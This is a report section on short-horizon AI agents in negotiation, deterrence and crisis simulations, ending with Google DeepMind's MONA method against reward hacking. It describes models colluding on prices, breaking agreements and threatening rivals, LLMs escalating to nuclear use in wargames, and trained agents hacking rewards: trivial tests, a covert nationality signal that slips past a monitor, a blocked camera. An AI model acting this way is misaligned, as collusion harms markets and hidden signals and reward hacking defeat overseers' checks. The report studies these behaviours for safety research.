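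An aggressive design can also fail for reasons unrelated to its rivals. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents whose copies all face the same uncertain environment, where only those that take the rewarded action reproduce. If the environment rewards completing a task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the rest, a copy that always pursues the task succeeds more often than one that sometimes follows the rule. But a design whose copies all pursue the task dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. The fastest-growing design has 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% follow the rule. A company that sells thousands of identical hard-bargaining agents takes a comparable risk, since one court ruling or change in a platform's rules could make all of them unprofitable at once.

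## Language-model negotiators and the people who choose them

The population models assume that deployers can compare earnings, but a person whose AI agent sells a broken folding bike for $38 can't easily tell that another agent would have got $65. Both prices come from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents traded their owners' belongings.

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees to have AI agents buy and sell for them. Its AI model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend, and for a week the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees.

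Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people handed over the goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000. The participants didn't know which market was real or how the four differed until they completed a survey.

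| | Opus compared with Haiku | Chance of a gap this large if the models were equal |
|---|---|---|
| **Deals per person** | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| **Price received for the same item** | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| **Price paid for the same item** | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| **Chance that a listed item sold** | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| **Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7** | 0.22 points higher | 37.8% |
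| **Market the owner preferred** | 17 chose Opus, 11 chose Haiku | 34.5% |

The average price was $20.05, so an owner with the weaker agent lost about an eighth of that on each sale or purchase. The gap seems to have been widest when one model traded with the other. Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers an average of $24.18, while Opus buyers paid Opus sellers $18.63. These averages don't adjust for differences in the items sold.

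### What the owners noticed

The survey responses barely reflected this. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. They ranked their results after seeing all four sets side by side, a comparison an ordinary customer could not make, and 11 of them still preferred the results Haiku had got them.

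Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. I think the evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because only 28 people made the comparison. Of these, 17 (61%) preferred the Opus result, and if that is the true rate, it would take about 170 people to detect the preference reliably. A person might also sensibly give up a few dollars to get a snowboard they like. But nobody could have measured the price gap from their own experience, because each participant in the real market took part in only about five deals on average, counting both sales and purchases.

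Opus and Haiku differ in capability, but neither was given a shorter horizon than the other, and the agents did not face rivals that had committed to a threat. The experiment therefore provides evidence about whether deployers notice a loss and want to switch, but doesn't show whether myopia would cause such a loss. It does suggest that if myopia took an eighth off every deal, most individual users would keep using the same agent.

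### Telling an agent to bargain hard

An owner whose agent seems to bargain poorly may not be able to fix the problem by changing its instructions. Some of Anthropic's participants told their agents from the start to bargain aggressively, including one who wanted his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the instruction had no statistically significant effect on sellers' prices. It also had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid.

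The agents weren't ignoring their instructions. One participant asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout, including while negotiating over a bike. Anthropic acknowledges that its result is in some tension with a study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that the way people prompt their agents affects the outcome.

In Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, told Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade on their behalf. The researchers then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

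The remedy of keeping a short horizon and changing the agent's goal works only if the new goal changes what the agent does and the rival knows about it. A private request to bargain hard may meet neither condition. The agent may use tougher language without holding out for a better price, and the rival has no reason to expect it to hold out.

### Opponents who walk away

Ruthless agents can end up with no deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues, reports on a tournament in which people from over 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent faced every other in several scenarios, from simple sales to contracts with many terms, for more than 180,000 negotiations in total.

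One entrant, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. According to GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, and it made so few deals that it struggled to gain much for itself. If an agent closes 90% of its negotiations and takes half the gains each time, it averages 45% of what is available. An agent that insists on 80% of the gains must close more than 56% of its negotiations to beat that.

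*Advancing AI Negotiations* scored agents separately for warmth and dominance. It found that warm agents reached more deals while dominant ones claimed more of the value, so firmness itself was not the problem. An agent called "Therapist 2.0" combined warmth and dominance. It was instructed to build rapport above all, then use whatever it had learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. Before each negotiation, the overall winner, "NegoMate", worked out how much each issue mattered and at what point it would walk away. Fixing a walk-away point in advance is a modest form of commitment, and a short-horizon agent can keep to it.

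The walkouts also count against the premise that a short-horizon agent always gives way. An agent that cares only about the present deal should accept anything better than no deal. Some of the ruthless agent's demands may have been worse than no deal, but language models may also refuse terms they consider unfair, much as people in laboratory experiments refused to cooperate fully with extortioners. Yao and colleagues found that concern for fairness was central to their agents' reasoning. But the tournament tested negotiating styles, not binding commitments. An agent that could prove its price was final might have fared better than one that sounded ruthless.

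Tough negotiators can also lose deals to competitors on their own side of the market. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated freight market in which every shipper negotiates with every carrier at once. A matching procedure then pairs them. Shippers prefer the carrier that agreed to the lowest price and carriers prefer the shipper that agreed to the highest, so a carrier that negotiates a good price can still lose the job to one that accepted less.

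One agent learned to negotiate in isolated, one-on-one practice. As a carrier, it beat all eight rival designs when carriers were scarce. But when shippers were scarce, the share of negotiations in which it found a match fell from 62% to 16%. A deployer who tested it only in one-on-one negotiations would have had no warning of this drop.

Some failures were unrelated to strategy, though anyone who looked only at earnings could easily have blamed the agents' bargaining or their horizon. A related agent, trained against rivals, kept its match rate above 91%, but as a shipper it earned less than each of its eight competitors in two of three market conditions. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues traced this to a mismatch between the figures the agent received in training and in the tournament. They also entered nine fairly small language models. One made a match only 2.5% of the time because the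 researchers' computer took too long to produce its replies.

A large, sudden loss is much easier to see. Inc. Russia, a business news site, describes a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which three language models ran competing vending machines. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to keep drinks at $2.15 or more and immediately charged $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched Sol's price the next day. Across six runs, however, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for the third model, Kimi K3. It also offered competitors wholesale discounts if they kept to the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused.

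The models recognized that they were in a simulation, and the test provides anecdotes more than a reliable ranking. Still, it shows that current agents will make threats without being told to. Their threats weren't necessarily commitments, since nothing bound the agents to carry them out. Rivals also have little reason to believe threats from an agent that breaks its agreements so readily.

### Choosing a model by its results

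A company that suspects a loss can test several models and keep the best. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) studied how well this works. The researchers had ten open-weight models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, play each other in five games. Each pairing played 300 separate one-round games, and the researchers scaled the payoffs from 0 (the worst possible) to 100 (the best).

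In Chicken, the model with the highest score, Granite 4.1 3B, never held course and scored 87.5. The larger Granite 4.1 8B held course 96% of the time and scored 69.6, the lowest of the ten models. The apparent advantage of yielding depends on how bad a crash is. Mammadli and colleagues used the default payoffs of the platform that ran the games and don't report them, though the scores limit what they can be.

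A model that never dares scores highest when its opponent also yields, so Granite 4.1 3B's average of 87.5 means that mutual yielding is worth at least 87.5. Compared with mutual yielding, a crash therefore loses at least 87.5 points and winning gains at most 12.5, a ratio of at least seven to one. In the version of Chicken used so far in this report, a crash loses 5 and winning gains 2, a ratio of two and a half to one.

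The lower ratio would probably have reversed the ranking. Granite 4.1 8B's score implies that its opponents dared in roughly 30% of their games. If the models had made the same choices in the earlier version of Chicken, a driver facing such opponents would have earned 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 by holding course and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 by yielding. Yielding won in this study because crashes carried such a large penalty. The players also moved simultaneously, so no model could respond to a commitment.

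A model's results in one game poorly predicted its results in another. Llama 3.3 70B came first in quantity competition, where it played aggressively, and second from last in Chicken. Larger models scored only slightly better overall, so a deployer couldn't rely on size to choose a model either.

Telling the models apart took many trials. Ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks often give stable results after about five repetitions. In these games, the share of model pairs with a detectable difference levelled off only at around 150 runs, and in some games the differences were still too small to detect at 300. Putting 95% of the pairs in the same order as the full 300 runs did took 20 runs in quantity competition and 200 in Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing a budget between battlefields. A business negotiating with real suppliers would also face changing opponents and goods.

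Mammadli and colleagues tested programs that choose which model to use each round, based on payoff and running cost together. One program used a simple statistical method called Thompson sampling, which keeps an estimate of how well each model has done, along with its uncertainty, draws a random value from each estimate, and uses the model with the highest draw. It beat every other selector, including a language model asked to study past rounds and choose, in all five games. But in quantity competition, a company would have done better by using Llama 3.1 8B throughout.

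Selectors like this could speed up the removal of weak agents, because no manager has to review the accounts first. But an opponent might exploit Thompson sampling much as the Up–Down leader exploits a learner, because the method gives old results as much weight as new ones. Two variants that forget or discount old results would react sooner, but they earned less than the plain version when selectors competed.

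Any ranking can also go out of date. Hadfield and Koh point out that an AI agent's value to its buyer depends on which agents other people have bought, since one type may do well by exploiting another. Even if a company measured its agent carefully last year, the results may not hold against the agents it faces now.

### Changing the horizon in the prompt

None of these comparisons isolates the horizon. Yao and colleagues come closest, because they gave agents running on the same model different instructions about how far ahead to look. In one of their games, two agents choose how much to produce, and each unit earns 15 minus their combined output. The profits for several pairs of choices are:

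| | First agent's output | Second agent's output | First agent's profit | Second agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both best respond** | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| **First agent holds back** | 4 | 5 | 24 | 30 |
| **Both hold back** | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| **Second agent commits to 7.5** | 3.75 | 7.5 | 14.1 | 28.1 |

Myopic agents settle at 5 each. Agents told to maximise their total over all rounds recognised that the game was repeated, but they changed their output slowly and cautiously, and their behaviour depended on their random opening moves. A deployer who changed only this instruction might see little benefit and change it back.

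Agents cooperated steadily when they had much fuller instructions. In a related game about bidding for a shared resource, the prompt included an explanation that if everyone cut their bids by the same proportion, they would keep their shares and pay less. It also included instructions to signal with a low bid, match low bids from others, and punish anyone who took advantage. In one run, an agent cut its bid to 0.1 while its opponent bid 0.2, and earned 0.57. A bid of about 0.43 would have earned it 0.94 that round, but it chose to stay at 0.1 in the hope that its opponent would lower its bid too.

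In a run of the quantity game, one agent restricted its output in the second round, at a small loss, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75. The researchers then made the second agent raise its output to 5.625. The first responded with 5, slightly more than the 4.69 that would have maximised its own profit. If the second agent had stayed at 5.625, producing 5 instead of 4.69 would have reduced the first agent's profit by only 0.1 and the second's by 1.8. When the researchers made the second agent cut its output sharply, the first resumed cooperating. Cooperation faded near the end, and in the last round the first agent played its best response, as a myopic agent would have done from the start.

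The researchers didn't test a committed rival, the case in the table's last row, but the same arithmetic shows how a longer horizon could help against one. If the second agent commits to producing 7.5, a first agent that best responds earns 14.1 instead of 25. If the first agent keeps producing 5, it earns 12.5 and the rival's profit falls from 28.1 to 18.8, less than the rival would earn without the commitment. Holding out therefore lowers the first agent's profit by only 1.6 a round, but it works only if the rival can still change course. An agent told to ignore future rounds won't try it unless its deployer also tells it to punish such commitments.

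### How many deals it takes to notice a loss

Whether a deployer ever tries such a change depends on seeing the loss in the first place. Suppose a deployer wants to compare two agents whose average earnings differ by *d* per encounter, and each agent's earnings vary from one encounter to the next with a standard deviation of σ. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the deployer needs about

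16σ²/*d*²

encounters for each agent. Halving the loss quadruples the number needed.

Suppose a deployer's agent averages 2 in most encounters but 0 against committed rivals, a replacement would average 2 against everyone, and σ is 1. If one opponent in five is a committed rival, the gap between the two agents is 0.4, and the deployer needs about 100 encounters with each to detect the difference. If one in fifty is, the gap is 0.04 and the deployer needs about 10,000. Deployers are therefore least likely to notice the loss when committed rivals are rare, which is also when a committed agent earns the most from each encounter.

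Large deployers have ways to detect differences between agents despite noisy results. In Anthropic's two mixed markets, 44 items were sold by Opus in one and by Haiku in the other. The average gap between each item's two prices was $3.64, and there was only a 1.1% chance of a gap that large if the models had been equal. This comparison revealed a difference that 28 people's rankings of their own results had not. Companies can't usually sell the same item twice, but they can divide similar deals between two agents at random. GlobeNewswire says Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents for supplier deals at scale, which would give them enough records for such a comparison.

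Some deployers can therefore notice losses much more easily than others. A person who sells a few belongings a year will probably never detect a loss of 10% or so, and imitation among such users will be slow and error-prone. A company with thousands of comparable deals can detect much smaller losses if it runs the comparison. Individuals could use the same kind of evidence if a marketplace or reviewer published it.

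Even a good comparison shows the company which agent earns more, but not why. The company may replace a weak short-horizon agent with a stronger model that happens to plan further ahead, and so lengthen the horizon. But if a developer offers a highly capable model with a short horizon, the same kind of comparison could lead the company to choose it over a less capable model that plans further ahead.

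## Deterrence, patrols and simulated crises

A state can't rerun a crisis to see whether another agent would have handled it better, whereas a company can compare two negotiating agents over thousands of deals. Short-horizon agents also look most dangerous in security, because deterrence often means accepting a loss now to change how others behave later.

### Fighting early challengers to deter later ones

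The standard model of this problem is about shops. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, study a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors, one after another. Each competitor decides once whether to enter the market, and the store then either gives way or starts a price war. With payoffs that fit their assumptions:

| | Store earns | Competitor earns |
|---|---|---|
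| **Competitor stays out** | 2 | 0 |
| **Competitor enters, store gives way** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Competitor enters, store fights** | −1 | −0.5 |

A myopic store gives way every time, since 0 is better than −1, so every competitor enters. The economist Reinhard Selten showed that a far-sighted store also earns 0 if everyone knows how many competitors there are. Its only reason to fight a competitor is to frighten off later ones, so it has no reason to fight the last one, which enters whatever happened before. The store then has no reason to fight the second-last either, and so on back to the first.

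Kreps and Wilson restore the deterrent by assuming that competitors see a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it would rather fight than give way. An ordinary store can then profit from fighting, because this keeps competitors unsure, while giving way even once would show them that it isn't strong. In their equilibrium, a competitor with *n* − 1 others still to come stays out if it thinks the probability that the store is strong is above (1/2)ⁿ. If that probability starts at 10%, the first 97 of 100 competitors stay out. If it starts at 1%, the first 94 do. A companion article by Milgrom and Roberts also found that fighting early competitors can be rational because it deters later ones.

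Foresight helps a lot here, because a patient store would earn 2 points from each competitor it kept away, while the myopic store earns nothing from them. But the strong store doesn't need foresight, since fighting earns it more than giving way even today. An owner can give a myopic agent the same preference by deducting 2 points whenever it gives way, much as the employer in Chicken deducted points for yielding. This deters competitors even if they don't see the deduction, as long as they see the price wars and already thought such a store was possible.

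### Why challengers stop after six fights

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) proves a much more general result. A long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each care only about one encounter. Suppose the opponents think there is some positive probability that the player will always take the action it would most like to commit to. Then, in every Nash equilibrium, a sufficiently patient player earns close to its Stackelberg value, which is the payoff from that commitment, or more. The result needs some modification when players move in turn, because opponents may never see how the player would have responded.

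*Reputation* (Manea, 2016) gives the proof in a few lines, by counting how often opponents can be surprised. Suppose challengers start out giving a 1% chance that a defender always fights, and challenge whenever they think a fight is less than 50% likely. Each time they challenge and the defender fights, they update by Bayes' rule, dividing their probability that the defender always fights by the probability they had given to a fight. Because they are dividing by less than one half, their probability more than doubles. Six doublings would raise it from 1% to 64%, and a seventh would take it above 100%, which is impossible. A defender that always fights therefore faces at most six challenges.

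In general, if μ is the starting probability and challengers stop once they expect a fight with probability π, the number of challenges is at most ln μ / ln π. The limit rises slowly as μ shrinks. If challengers stop at even odds of a fight, it is nine challenges when μ is one in a thousand and 19 when μ is one in a million. Challengers' boldness affects the limit more. If they stop only when they are 90% sure of a fight, a μ of 1% allows up to 43 challenges.

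The defender has to be patient enough to pay for these fights. In the chain-store example, if the store gives each encounter δ times the weight of the one before and the six fights all come first, its average payoff is

δ⁶ × 2 + (1 − δ⁶) × (−1).

This is 1.82 when δ is 0.99, 0.59 when it is 0.9, and −0.95 when it is 0.5. Giving way every time earns 0, so the guarantee is worth having only when δ exceeds about 0.83.

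### Patrols that an attacker can study

A police force guarding an airport also gains from commitment, but it needs to commit to being unpredictable. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) analyses cases where a defender has too few guards to cover every target and an attacker studies the patrols before choosing where to strike. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program based on this model, ARMOR, to place checkpoints on roads and assign bomb-sniffing dogs to terminals. The US Federal Air Marshals Service has used a similar program, IRIS, to choose which flights carry armed marshals.

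Suppose one dog team guards two terminals and stops any attack on the terminal it is guarding. An attack on the unguarded terminal does 3 units of damage if it is the large one and 1 if it is the small one. If the team always guards the large terminal, the attacker strikes the small one and does 1 unit of damage. If the team guards the large terminal on a random three-quarters of days and the small one on the rest, the expected damage is 0.75 at either terminal, and no other split does better. An attacker who watches for months can learn these odds but still can't predict where the dogs will be on a given day.

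Committing to fixed odds can backfire if the other side isn't watching. Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate this with a general game, in which the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players choose at the same time, the row player chooses Up and the other player chooses Left, and each gets 1. If the row player visibly commits to choosing Up half the time, the other player is indifferent between Left and Right, and a slight change in the odds would make Right strictly better. When the other player responds with Right, the row player gets about 2.5. But if the other player hasn't noticed the commitment and still chooses Left, the row player gets only 0.5.

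Many security games don't carry this risk. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that it disappears when a guard who can cover a group of targets can also be assigned to any part of that group. The best patrol to commit to is then also an equilibrium strategy when the attacker can't observe it, so the defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker is watching. The airport meets the condition because each dog team covers one terminal at a time. Air marshals may not, because they fly round trips, so guarding one flight can mean guarding another. In randomly generated games that broke the condition, the best commitment was almost always an equilibrium strategy anyway. Exceptions were much more common when the attacker could hit several targets at once.

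The program that runs the patrols can be entirely myopic. Each morning it draws a random number that determines where the dogs go. The agency did the planning when it calculated the odds for each location, which requires a fair idea of what the attacker wants. A program that instead sent the dogs wherever an attack seemed most likely that day could be easier to exploit, because an attacker who understood its predictions could stage suspicious activity at one terminal and strike the other. The agency therefore has no reason to replace its simple program with one that plans ahead.

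### Threats and deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

Crises between states involve bargaining as well as guarding. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intended action. Each then chose its actual action, which could differ from the announced one, from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides acted simultaneously, and each later saw whether the other had done what it announced.

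At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Threats seldom worked. Payne counted 285 of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27%. Opponents de-escalated less often after actual tactical nuclear use, 14% or 18% of the time in two different counts. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

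GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to back them up. Its opponents learned to ignore them, and it lost every open-ended game against another model. When the game had a deadline, it behaved very differently:

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

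GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with deadlines. Payne suggests that restraint in open-ended games left GPT-5.2 free to act on a later turn, but that a deadline made restraint equivalent to defeat. If so, a long future made GPT-5.2 easier to bully. According to reputation theory, a patient player should be harder to bully, so a longer horizon apparently helps an agent only if it uses the time to build the right reputation.

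However, the deadlines came with different stories. In some, hesitation would mean annihilation or the end of the model's government, so the time limit may not have caused the whole change. A deadline also shortens the game rather than the agent's horizon. No model in the study had instructions to ignore future turns.

In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then, on turn 19, ordered multiple tactical nuclear strikes against an opponent that had predicted it would hold back. The simulation sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent accidents, and it turned this order into all-out nuclear war. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned the surprise. The game should still worry safety researchers, because a short horizon is supposed to prevent an agent from behaving well for a long time and then striking.

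### What the simulations can show about states

The rules of Payne's game encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities had little effect until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. None of the models ever made a concession, but a concession could only lose them territory.

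In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found much less escalation than Payne did, under different rules. Their AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely, and they avoided war even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When that side was told to settle a border dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't know whether the aims or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also describes simulations in which stalemates and pauses were more common than decisive victories, whereas 86% of Payne's games ended in a knockout.

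Larger tests suggest that models are too inconsistent to make reliable threats. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, with many variations and five repetitions of each. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended threatening to use them 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. All five answers to the same question agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

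Small changes to the question also affected the models' answers. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies. Actual policies can't explain the results of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which used two fictional countries and changed only the language of the prompt. Some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

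Such variation would undermine a reputation for toughness. In Kreps and Wilson's model, giving way once ends the deterrent. An agent that fights 90% of the time, with each decision independent of the last, has a 53% chance of fighting six times in a row.

These experiments reveal little about how human leaders would behave. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that a game between language models produces data only about language models. They also suspect that the models learned to escalate from writing about nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than backing down or accepting defeat. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that governments shouldn't use wargames run with language models to shape doctrine or crisis response without an auditable case that doing so is safe, though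 such games can expose faults in AI advisers.

For now, a state is more likely to use a language model as an adviser than as a commander. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If the model is myopic, leaders can still plan for the long term, provided they notice what its advice leaves out.

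### When giving way is final

The best argument against a short horizon in security is that a state may not survive long enough to correct its mistake. Suppose a rival demands a territory in ten slices, and the defender loses 1 unit of value by giving up a slice and 3 by fighting over it. A myopic agent gives up all ten, and each decision looks correct on its own. If one fight would have persuaded the rival to stop, a far-sighted agent would have fought and lost 3 units instead of 10. By the time the defender's government notices the pattern, it may have no territory left from which to defend itself.

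If the rival demands all ten slices at once, the myopic agent fights, because losing 10 is worse than the loss of 3 from fighting. A short horizon is therefore most dangerous when a disaster arrives in steps, each too small to be worth resisting. Counting the next four slices is enough to prevent this, because the agent would then fight over the first slice rather than lose 4. A government could also keep the myopic agent and tell it to treat the loss of any slice as a loss of 4.

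Foresight does less to deter a devastating first strike. After such a strike, retaliation may protect nothing, so an agent that judges actions only by their consequences may have no reason to retaliate, however far ahead it looks. Deterrence then depends on a commitment made before the attack. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated systems can make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control.

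### When both sides have committed

If both sides can build a reputation, neither can count on the other to give way. Kreps and Wilson extend their model to a single competitor that can enter repeatedly and has its own reputation to protect. The result resembles a price war in which each side keeps fighting, hoping the other will give up first, even when both are almost certain to lose money in the short run.

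Payne saw something similar when Claude played itself. Each side considered the other's statements highly credible, and the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played itself, credibility was also high, but neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Each result comes from a single game, but both fit the idea that credibility makes a crisis safer only if the sides are credibly committed to restraint.

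A chain store can lose six price wars and recover the money later, but a state may not recover from one nuclear exchange. In the earlier payoff formula, raising the loss from a fight from 1 to 1,000 lowers the payoff guaranteed to a patient defender (δ = 0.99) from 1.82 to about −57. Foresight is therefore most useful in small early disputes, where a state can show resolve without losing much. As fights become more destructive, the patient player's advantage shrinks and the danger of a commitment race grows.

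Accidents add to this danger, because the reputation models assume that everyone knows what the defender meant to do. In Payne's simulation, each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident. Payne chose these rates for the game, not as estimates for real arsenals. At 10% per action, two states each taking one such action per turn have a 65% chance of at least one accident within five turns. If both had committed to answering every escalation with a larger one, that accident could start a war that neither had chosen.

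## What short-horizon training protects against and what it costs

Deployers who gave up short horizons would lose a protection against *reward hacking*, in which an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. Some hacks take a single step, as when a chatbot flatters a user. Others take several steps that look harmless on their own, such as covering a sensor now to collect an undeserved reward later. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks, even ones nobody would recognise.

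### Scoring each step by itself

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes an agent in state *s* towards the action *a* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + E[*v*(*s*′)],

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the state that follows, and *v*(*s*′) is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. MONA replaces the second term:

*r*(*s*, *a*) + *A*(*s*, *a*).

Here *A* is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent acts, the overseer scores the action, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The next action gets its own score, which has no effect on the earlier one. The overseer may consult forecasters or ask the agent to explain itself, but mustn't use the actual outcome.

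Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program and earns a reward equal to the fraction of those tests it passes. Thorough tests score 0.10 and trivial ones 0.09, and the program passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours trivial tests, which total 1.09 against 0.70 for thorough ones. MONA favours thorough tests because it leaves out the later reward when training the test-writing step.

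Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence its current score, including by misleading the overseer about its current step.

### Code, loans and a covered camera

The first MONA experiment used this two-step coding task, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 649 training problems. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for coverage. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write simple tests and code that passed them, and its training score rose. The MONA agent had a lower training score, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, so we can't tell from this experiment how much MONA would help or hinder a strong programmer.

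In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, was less sure what would happen if the overseer scored thorough and trivial tests equally. MONA would then give the agent no reason to prefer either. Lindner thought the scoring model had in practice favoured more comprehensive tests, as a human overseer probably would. MONA therefore relies on the overseer at least slightly preferring the honest step.

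In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

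The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored well above that, and a monitor looking for references to nationality found almost nothing. The ordinary agent had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched the nationalities, the ordinary agent's decisions became much less accurate, while the MONA agent's accuracy hardly changed.

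In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the rates from the original release and adds a version in which a learned model supplies the approval:

| | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
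|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| **MONA, ideal approval** | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| **MONA, best learned approval** | 0.0% | 11.9% |

In the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, ordinary training led the agent to the trick in only two runs out of three. But retraining with MONA also worked on an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and it took about as long as training a new one. MONA therefore removed the incentive to use the trick, rather than merely keeping the agent from discovering it.

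The ideal approval came from a policy that already solved the task, and few deployers will have such a policy. Heath trained the learned version for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has few chances to cheat. The last row shows how much performance can depend on the overseer, but it is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

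### Strategies the overseer doesn't recognise

With perfect approval, a MONA agent would find the best possible policy. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if approval equals the reward an expert could get by taking over after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It does worse than an ordinarily trained agent when an action is valuable only because of a follow-up the overseer wouldn't think of.

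Suppose a negotiator can open with a familiar offer worth 10, or with an unusual one worth 15 if the right moves follow. An overseer who would follow the unusual offer with the usual moves values it at 6, so the MONA agent makes the familiar offer. With ordinary training, the agent may discover the better offer by trial and error.

MONA's designers give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Filan, who follows computer Go, is less pessimistic, because commentators seemed to understand the move fairly well once they had seen it. Some openings discovered by AI look wrong until a player has followed them for about ten of a game's roughly 200 moves. Overseers with time to explore the consequences might therefore recognise many strategies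 they could not have invented. Lindner expects this to let MONA agents become much better than their overseers at tasks such as research. Filan suggested measuring the effect by training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur.

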